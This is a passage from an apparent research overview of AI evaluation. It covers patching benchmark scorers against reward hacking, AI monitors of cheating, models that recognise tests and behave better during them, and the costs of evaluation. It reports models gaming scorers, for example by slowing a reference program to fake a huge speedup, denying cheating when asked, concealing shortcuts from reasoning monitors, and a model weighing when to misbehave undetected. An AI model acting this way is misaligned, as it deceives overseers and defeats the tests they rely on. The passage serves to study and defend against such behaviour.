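The solver is necessary because a scorer can block all cheating by rejecting every solution. This nearly happened in an experiment on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors. To save computing, the researchers checked each repair with one fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The reference did not use a standard function that the task instructions demonstrate, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that function. By the last round, the scorer rejected every honest solution along with every attack.

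The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected honest solutions and had it loosen the rules. Honest attempts passed again, and the attacks still failed. On Terminal-Bench, where the loop had a real solver, the improvement was smaller. In both experiments a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro tested the result:

| Attempts that pass | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
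|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The zeros for KernelBench are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the scorer, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be for defences against jailbreaks. The loop's own hacker, which did adapt, was still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped. All of these results come from a single task, although the other KernelBench tasks use the same scorer.

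Loosening the rules sometimes let attacks through. When the researchers made the same change to the fifth-round scorer, the pass rate for honest attempts rose from 0% to 98%, but the pass rate for attacks without hints also rose from 0% to 61%. Much of that scorer's apparent protection had come from rejecting almost everything.

On Terminal-Bench, the repairs lowered the pass rate of honest attempts by 11 points. In a task to debug a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compares part of the calculation with a reference. The check stops models that fake the output, but also rejects a valid solution that uses a common variation of the method. The solver tries each repaired task only once, so it can miss a check that blocks an approach it didn't take. A maintainer who repairs a benchmark in this way can't compare new scores with old ones, because even a model that never cheats may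 score lower.

Such a repair makes the scorer more accurate only if models cheat often enough. Let c be the share of attempts in which the model tries to cheat, and suppose those attempts succeed as often as the attacks without hints. Per attempt, the repair prevents 0.22c false passes and adds 0.11(1 − c) false rejections. These are equal when c is one third, so the repair adds more errors than it removes for a model that cheats less often than that. It may still be worthwhile, because false passes favour the models that cheat, while false rejections affect all models, though not always equally.

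The loop finds only the exploits that its hacker can find, and access to the scorer's code helps the hacker a great deal. In one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by that of the hacker's program, so the hacker slowed the reference down and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, a stronger model never found this exploit. But some exploits discovered by people require ideas that models still miss, which may explain why published exploits kept working so often on Terminal-Bench.

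Some tasks cannot be scored reliably from inside the container. One asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. A better scorer also cannot stop a developer who controls the harness from feeding answers to the model.

### Preventing cheating or detecting it afterwards

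Closing loopholes by restricting what the model can access is less likely to reject honest solutions than adding checks to the scorer. Thaman blocked access to grading data, protected the scoring files, enforced strict output formats and randomised some intermediate results. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

*ImpossibleBench* found more of a tradeoff. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, as expected, since models couldn't see the false values they had to produce. But it also lowered scores on the original tasks, where models use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored those scores, though models could still write code that recognised the tested inputs.

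Another measure is to let models stop and flag a faulty task for a person. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried this on tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

Detection searches the record of each run for cheating and leaves the scorer unchanged. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If cheating adds 20 points to a model's score, monitors with the SWE-bench catch rates would leave the score between 7 and nearly 12 points too high. A monitor also has to read every run of every model, while a repair to the scorer protects all later runs.

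Monitors often look for a model's stated reasons, but models don't always give them. In Thaman's experiment, 28% of the cheating attempts by models with visible reasoning contained no explicit justification. Asking the model afterwards doesn't work well either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

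Human reviewers are more dependable but can't read everything. METR (2025) published transcripts that include 103 examples of models reward hacking unprompted. They also include 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless and did not review by hand. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be about 490 runs. That is nearly five times the number of confirmed examples, though some of the mislabelled runs may involve behaviour other than reward hacking.

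Detection can reveal loopholes that nobody anticipated, and it works on completed runs. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, advises evaluators to search for cheating proactively. CAISI built an AI tool to search transcripts from its own past evaluations. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others. Detection and prevention work best together, because evaluators can close the new loopholes they detect.

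Closing every loophole also removes evidence about the model, because a model that can't cheat in a test may still cheat elsewhere. METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR also welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. In an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a small training run penalised openly discussed shortcuts, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

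A drop in detected cheating could mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR would be more worried about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR had already observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and outside testers can't rule out evasion without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

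## Models that recognise they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test, which can undermine an evaluation even if its questions are new and its scorer has no loopholes. Tests of conduct are affected most, because a model that recognises an honesty test can pass it by being honest only until the test ends. Recognising an algebra test matters less because the model still has to do the algebra.

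### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the first large study, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The discrimination score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against a human baseline of 0.92.

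Asking a model whether it is being tested raises the possibility of a test, so the answer measures an ability that the model may not use unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they are to do so.

Evaluators can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses suspicions the model doesn't write down. Interpretability tools showed that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The number of remarks can also rise for reasons other than greater suspicion. Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed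 the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, according to a summary titled *Evaluation Awareness*.

The third approach is to read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record these activations, h, on prompts labelled as tests or real use, then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for tests and low for real use. The resulting probe does not rely on what the model says, but it may detect only that a prompt looks like an exam, which need not affect what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of a test does not necessarily predict whether the model will mention the test or how strongly its output will reflect it.

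The measures can give very different results for the same model. Williams and colleagues applied three of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. For the other two, they searched the model's reasoning for explicit suspicion of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work).

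| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Explicit suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |

The copy relied largely on obvious features of format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The 100% for reward-hacking tests therefore shows that those tests are easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 was thinking about a test while it worked. Most of the real conversations the copy mistook for tests seemed to come from users informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

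### The position in late 2026

In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. For each transcript from its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal state, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

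The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of the same model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it, and because the tests used different scenarios.

Neither figure shows whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may suspect a test but should behave the same either way. If it did, even 96% awareness would do little harm to a test of conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

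### Does recognition change conduct?

Evaluators can study the effect of test awareness by telling a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is probably relevant to Claude Mythos 5.2 as well, because it and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

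Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark of such traps, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a Terminal-Bench task that had exploitable flaws and was not built as a trap. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 has mostly become better at avoiding traps it can recognise, but calls the work very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and the added line and the Terminal-Bench comparison each involved only one task.

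A larger comparison by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. When agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, all six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. The rate shifted substantially in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

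These two results are more compatible than they first appear. peralice's line stated that agent behaviour was being measured, so it revealed the objective as well as the test. A model's guess about what the evaluator wants may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, though that association alone does not prove causation.

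Randomly choosing which prompts include the added words shows that the words changed the model's behaviour, but not that they did so by changing what the model believed about the test. A line about measuring behaviour may simply remind the model to behave well.

Researchers can also intervene on the model's activations. In activation steering, they replace an internal state h with

h + λv,

where v is a direction associated with some concept and λ sets the strength. A negative λ suppresses the concept. When Anthropic suppressed features linked to awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, spoken awareness dropped from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Anthropic found a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour when it inhibited one awareness direction in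 a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. The steered model still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5 without steering. Other awareness directions and random ones had much smaller effects, Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

The random-direction control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size makes the model misbehave. It doesn't rule out a confound that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out, which is that the direction v may overlap with one that controls refusal. Suppressing v would then reduce both awareness and refusals, even if neither caused the other. Researchers could check this by applying the same steering in ordinary conversations where the model does not suspect a test. If misbehaviour rises just as much there, the steering probably affects conduct directly.

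Two further experiments suggest caution about the labels researchers give to steering directions. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it towards scheming did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output contains a marker that is highly sensitive to whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's frequency almost to zero, and no form of vector steering worked as well as such changes to the prompt. If steering leaves much of a model's awareness intact, the resulting change in behaviour is smaller than the full effect of that awareness.

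### Why a harder search produces stranger tests

An auditor looking for a model's worst behaviour adds temptation, opportunity and high stakes. These rarely occur together in ordinary use, so their combination is itself a sign of a test. A model that reasons consistently would update its odds by Bayes' rule:

odds of a test = prior odds × ∏ P(detail | test) / P(detail | real use).

The product runs over the details of the situation, assuming that they occur independently. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent that maintains a hospital's software would sabotage its own replacement. One conversation in 10,000 is a test, and the auditor adds three details. The frequencies here are invented:

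| Detail | How often in real use | How often in such tests | Probability of a test after this detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.01% |
| The agent has a password it doesn't need | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| An email announces that a new model will replace the agent tonight | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| A notice explains that nobody will record its actions until morning | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5 | 99.8% |

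The scenario with all three details is severe, because an agent that wanted to prevent its replacement could do serious harm and expect to get away with it. It is also so implausible that good conduct shows only how the model behaves when it is almost sure it is being tested. Removing the email and the notice would bring the probability back to 0.1%, but would also remove the motive and the chance to escape detection.

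The evaluator can keep weaker versions of both, such as a routine changelog that mentions an upgrade next month and a logging tool that returns an ordinary error. If each of these is ten times as common in tests as in real use, the probability of a test is about 9%. However, this milder temptation may not provoke sabotage from a model that would act under the stronger one.

Real audits run into the same problem. Clear statements by Mythos Preview that it was being tested appeared mainly in a few kinds of situation, including the most extreme scenarios. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

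Automated search can make test situations more or less realistic, depending on how the target model behaves when it recognises a test. If the model behaves well, a search that keeps whatever makes it fail will tend to discard the situations it recognises and move towards realistic ones. But if the model behaves worse when it thinks that nothing is real, the same search will favour obviously staged situations and collect failures that would not occur in use.

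### Making a test harder to recognise

The rewritten seed instructions and realism filter in Petri 2.0 cut signs of awareness by just under half. This figure covers both changes, so it does not show how much the filter contributed. A strict filter would flag the email and the notice in the hospital example, the two details that make the test severe.

Choosing a better setting can avoid some of this conflict. Souly and colleagues gave the model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and tested whether it would sabotage safety research. AI companies use models for research, so the role itself gives the model an opportunity to cause serious harm, and the auditor needs to add fewer suspicious details.

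Evaluators can also build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a user's conversation with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The last two rows of the table on GPT-5.2 show that the model, when asked, classified replayed and real conversations as tests at about the same rate (5.1% and 5.4%).

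Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model, the judge, pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a stronger judge might still find differences.

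Replays can be realistic and still give a wrong forecast. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they could in principle fix. Outsiders lack recent private conversations to replay. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

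The greater limitation is that replaying random conversations will probably miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives an agent access to passwords, and the model misuses them in 10 of 5,000 replays of such conversations. The failure rate in that group is 0.2%, which adds two failures per million conversations to the overall rate. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten from that group and almost certainly no misuse of passwords among them.

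This is a good compromise between search and realism because every sampled situation really happened. But it can't cover situations that have not happened yet, such as those created by a new model's new powers, and it doesn't make rare situations look ordinary. Choosing the strangest conversations could also increase the share in which users were testing the model.

OpenAI has built adversarial tests from failures of a long-running model in internal use, a method that requires a failure to happen first. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is better evidence that the tests are relevant to real use than a low score for test awareness.

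Steering a model's internals to suppress its awareness of being tested does not require a realistic scenario, so evaluators can use it with a severe one. They need access to those internals, which outside testers often lack, and they have to check that the steering has not damaged the model or directly weakened its refusals. Good behaviour under steering is strong evidence only if the steering removed most of the awareness, and in Sonnet 4.5 as much as 40% sometimes remained.

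### If suspicion makes a model behave, does it matter?

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might also behave well in use, because it can rarely be sure that a situation is real. The hospital example supports this, since the model would be just as convinced that it was in a test if the password, the email and the notice all turned up in a real hospital. In situations this strange, evaluators can therefore expect a model to behave in use as it does when it suspects a test.

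The argument is weaker for ordinary situations. Let a be the share of situations in which the model suspects a test, m its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and u its rate when it doesn't. Its overall rate is

am + (1 − a)u.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test (m = 0) and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of test situations, the evaluator measures a rate of 0.1%. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, roughly the share that GPT-5.2 classified as tests when asked, the rate in real use is 1.9%, or 19 times as high. The two rates match only if suspicion is equally common in tests and in real use, and the table on GPT-5.2 shows that it was far more common in tests. Harm in real use can also occur without dramatic clues, as when an agent hides a faulty result during routine work.

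A model that deliberately conceals bad aims may need more than the absence of suspicion before it acts. Suppose it would gain G by misbehaving in real use and lose L if it did so in a test. It misbehaves only if its probability q that the situation is real satisfies qG > (1 − q)L, or

q > L / (G + L).

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the model waits until it is more than 99% sure that it is in real use. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose keeping such a model below its threshold by making real use resemble a safety test. They present this as an idea for discussion and have not measured its effect. It could backfire on models like those Hsu and Arnesen studied, which made worse decisions in tests than in real use. It would also work only while the model remained in doubt, and months of consistent history in a real project may eventually convince the model that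 the project is real.

Developers could test the argument on their own traffic by comparing how often a model misbehaves in real conversations where it suspects a test and in those where it doesn't, but models express suspicion explicitly too rarely for this to work well. Of the 299,000 real conversations that Williams and colleagues searched, 0.018% is about 54. Even if none of those 54 contained misbehaviour, the true rate among such conversations could be as high as 5%.

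## What it costs to build, run and check an evaluation

Fresh questions, human baselines, repaired scorers and stronger attackers all cost money. An evaluator pays once per set of tasks to write the tasks and time people doing them. Each new model adds the cost of running it, attacking it and reading the results. If a test saturates within months, the evaluator also has to pay to build a new one.

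### Writing the tasks

In 2024 Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. That comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set, which is low because most of them could not win a prize. Harder problems cost far more. In May 2025 Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each new FrontierMath problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. At that price, 50 problems would cost $375,000.

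According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), experts earned about $100 an hour to write and check the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and a motivated expert could solve at most two an hour. At that rate and speed, one careful check of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter for Humanity's Last Exam would have cost $650,000, more than the exam's total prize money. This helps explain why its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

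Tasks for agents take longer to write because each one needs files, working software and a scorer. *AgentSynth* (2025) collects the labour behind several older benchmarks. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, give a recent figure for eight tasks that test how well a model designs AI experiments. The last column prices all three at the GPQA rate:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Hours to build each | Cost of each at $100 an hour |
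|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 412 | 4.4 | $440 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 17.1 | $1,710 |
| TasteVal | 8 | 30 | $3,000 |

*AgentSynth* assumes that labor costs $2 to $25 an hour, because graduate students build many of these datasets. At the top rate, a task in TheAgentCompany costs about $425, but few students could write tasks that challenge an experienced AI researcher.

### Timing people

Human baselines often cost more than the tasks. METR's first time horizons used more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Almost all of those hours went into 558 attempts at two sets of tasks, HCAST (mostly software) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). Only 286 of those attempts succeeded, so METR paid for nearly nine hours of work per success. At an assumed $100 an hour, all the baselines would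 cost about $253,000.

Some of the failures came from the way METR paid its contractors. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues believe this encouraged them to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

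The price also depends on who does the work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. Hiring the maintainers would have been much cheaper, but their times would have reflected knowledge of the code that a model starts without.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each attempt at a task cost $9,123 on average, including pay of $119 an hour, computing, and the coding model that ran the experiments. The 24 attempts cost about $219,000 in total. Building the eight tasks would have cost about $29,000 at the same hourly rate, less than a seventh as much.

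*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that one human baseline for each of its 110 three-hour tasks would cost only $4,950 at $15 an hour. The study still didn't run a controlled baseline, and instead estimated the times from the edit history of finished documents. Another substitute is to ask experts how long a task would take. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of consulting, banking and legal work, compared such estimates with real attempts at 96 tasks. The experts predicted an average of 1.70 hours, but the work took 1.37, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. Estimates for tasks that take weeks could be much further off.

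### Running the models

The best-documented model usage costs are those of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on shared benchmarks with the same software. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 at September 2025 token prices, or $1.84 a run.

The $40,000 does not include staff time. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Nine weeks of that work at $100 an hour would cost $36,000, almost as much as the runs. The software also needs upkeep. OpenAI broke several harnesses by removing one option from its API, and some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name.

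*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (March 2026) put the median cost of testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at about $800, where an agent is one model with one harness. By October 2026, HAL's data covered 54 models, but only nine of them had results on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes the missing results to the expense. Testing each of the 54 models six times with each of two harnesses would cost roughly $520,000 at the median price.

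Long tasks cost far more per run. On TasteVal, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $282 on average in October 2026. At that price, six attempts at each of eight tasks would cost about $13,500 per model. METR allowed more spending on a single task when it tested how well models can speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models worked on this task with budgets of up to $10,000 each. If all six used their full budgets, the task cost $60,000, 50% more than HAL's 21,730 runs.

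### Prizes and repeated attacks

Public competitions are a cheap way to collect attacks. Gray Swan's competition in spring 2025 offered $171,800 in prizes, or about 10 cents for each of its 1.8 million attempts and $2.80 for each success. The organisers also had to pay to run the models and judge the results.

The cost per success rises as models become more robust. In the later round, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At 10 cents per attempt, each success would cost $20. Participants who expect to win nothing may stop trying, so prizes would probably have to increase.

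Showing that a model rarely fails is also expensive. Putting its failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $5,500 at HAL's average price per run and $846,000 at TasteVal's. Evaluators can therefore afford to look for rare failures much more easily in short tasks than in long ones, where an agent has more opportunity to do harm.

### Reading, repairing and isolating

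Kwa and colleagues timed people grading models' changes to METR's code. Contractors took an average of eight minutes per run, while the code's maintainers took three and a half and agreed with one another much more closely. METR published 8,229 runs without reading them by hand. Checking them at those speeds would take between 480 and 1,100 hours and cost $48,000 to $110,000 at $100 an hour. Looking for hidden cheating in a long transcript would take longer than grading a short code change.

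The cost of AI readers depends heavily on the model. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, so using it to read all the logs once would have cost up to $37,500, nearly as much as the runs themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents per million, would have cost $250. The real amounts would probably be lower, because an agent's logs repeat a lot of text. Kapoor and colleagues used AI readers on four of the nine benchmarks and discovered that one harness had leaked answers to the models. They had already paid for that harness's runs and had to discard them.

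Finding faulty tasks takes expert time. For *APEX-Agents*, experts who had not worked on the tasks redid a fifth of them from scratch and found minor problems in 10%. That is about 14 hours of work for each faulty task found, or $1,400 at $100 an hour, not counting repairs. A repair that changes the scores also means rerunning the models. On HAL, rerunning nine models on one benchmark would cost about $4,400.

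Isolation requires extra machines and engineering work. Each TasteVal run has its own computer with a powerful graphics processor, which Jaffe and Sherburn price at $2.50 an hour. A run may use 40 hours of processor time, which costs $100, but it can last 120 hours, and renting the processor throughout would cost $300. HAL spreads its runs over hundreds of virtual machines, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the software that manages them as a significant engineering project. METR also has to set up access controls for unreleased models, and for open-weight models it needs a hosting company that keeps no data, because its tasks are private. Engineers' time probably costs more than the machines, especially when agents can attack other systems, but none of these projects gives a figure for it.

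### The annual cost of a test

These costs combine into a simple formula:

annual cost = B / L + M × R × c + K.

B is the cost of building one set of tasks, including the baselines, and L is the set's useful life in years. M is the number of models tested per year, R is the number of runs per model, c is the cost of a run, and K is the cost of checking. Prizes for attackers would be an additional cost.

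Suppose an evaluator wants 20 tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours each. At the current pace of progress, such a test lasts at most 9.2 months, or 0.77 years. The remaining assumptions are:

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 20 tasks, 60 hours each, $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Human baselines | 3 per task, 160 hours each, $100 an hour | $960,000 |
| Building, per year | $1,080,000 / 0.77 | $1,400,000 |
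| Running models, per year | 10 models, 6 runs on each task, $480 a run | $576,000 |
| Checking, per year | 1,200 runs, 1 hour each, $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Total per year | | about $2.1 million |

The $480 is 3% of the $16,000 it would cost to have a person do the task. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* (2026) gives roughly that ratio for frontier models on tasks as long as their time horizons. The ratio on TasteVal, $282 to $9,123, is also 3%. These tasks are much longer than current horizons, so the ratio may not hold for them.

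The total covers only the first set of tasks. If task length has to double every 3.6 months to keep up, it grows tenfold in a year, to about 1,600 hours. A new set of baselines would then cost $9.7 million. The next table changes the assumptions:

| Assumption | Annual cost with 160-hour tasks | New baselines a year later |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.1 million | $9.7 million |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | $1.4 million | $3.1 million |
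| One baseline per task | $1.3 million | $3.2 million |
| Both of these | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Half of all baselines fail, after full-length attempts | $3.3 million | $19.4 million |
| Tasks must stay at least four times the horizon | $7.0 million | $9.7 million |

Slower progress helps because each set lasts longer and its replacement requires a smaller increase in task length. The last row is the most worrying because a test that is precise for only two months costs more than three times as much per year, even before the tasks get longer.

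Using one baseline per task instead of three saves $640,000 on the first set, with only a modest loss of precision. Suppose the times of two typical people differ by a factor of 2.3, the spread in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and treat that factor as one standard deviation. The average over 20 tasks is then typically off by a factor of about 1.2 with one baseline per task and about 1.1 with three. The reanalysis of METR's data also suggests that the loss is modest, since allowing for uncertain human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. However, extra baselines also protect against failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail, an evaluator who pays for one per task will have no measured time for about half of the tasks.

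### Cheaper tokens, longer runs

Evaluations may not get cheaper when token prices fall. The cost of running a model on a task is the price per token, times the tokens per attempt, times the number of attempts. If the price halves but each attempt uses ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs five times as much. If the number of attempts also doubles, the total cost is ten times as large.

*AI's capability improvements* argues that the cost per task has risen because models complete longer tasks, while their cost relative to human labour has not increased. But an evaluator who needs ever longer tasks will still pay more per run if that ratio holds. At 3% of the cost of human labour, an attempt at a 1,600-hour task would cost about $4,800, and the 1,200 runs in the example would cost $5.8 million. The price of a given amount of AI work would have to fall tenfold in a year to keep the bill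 at $576,000.

An evaluator who wants to know what the most capable model can do has to pay for that model, whereas a business can choose a cheaper one if it is good enough. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

It is also unclear how much a model should be allowed to spend. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 do more thinking between experiments, which raised the cost by 53%. It then needed an estimated 1.38 times less computing to reach a given result, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. On HAL, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Spending more can therefore be a waste, but a small budget can make a model look weaker than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that models would do considerably better on TasteVal if they could spend as much as the experts. Six attempts per task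 at $9,123 each would cost $438,000 per model instead of $13,500.

### Shortages that money does not fix

In April 2026 *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR didn't add more long tasks, since it had the money. A METR employee replied that expense was not the only difficulty. MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR had built with Epoch AI, turned out to be less representative than the existing tasks, and models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished. According to another reply, the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years, and most tasks of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Separating such a task from its context may change what it measures.

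Experts are also scarce. The first set of tasks in the example needs 9,600 hours of baselines, nearly four times as many as METR used for its original time horizons. Finishing them in four weeks would take 60 skilled people working full time. One commenter pointed out that as tasks get longer, fewer people can complete them. The people who can do the tasks in tests of AI research are also the ones AI companies want to hire.

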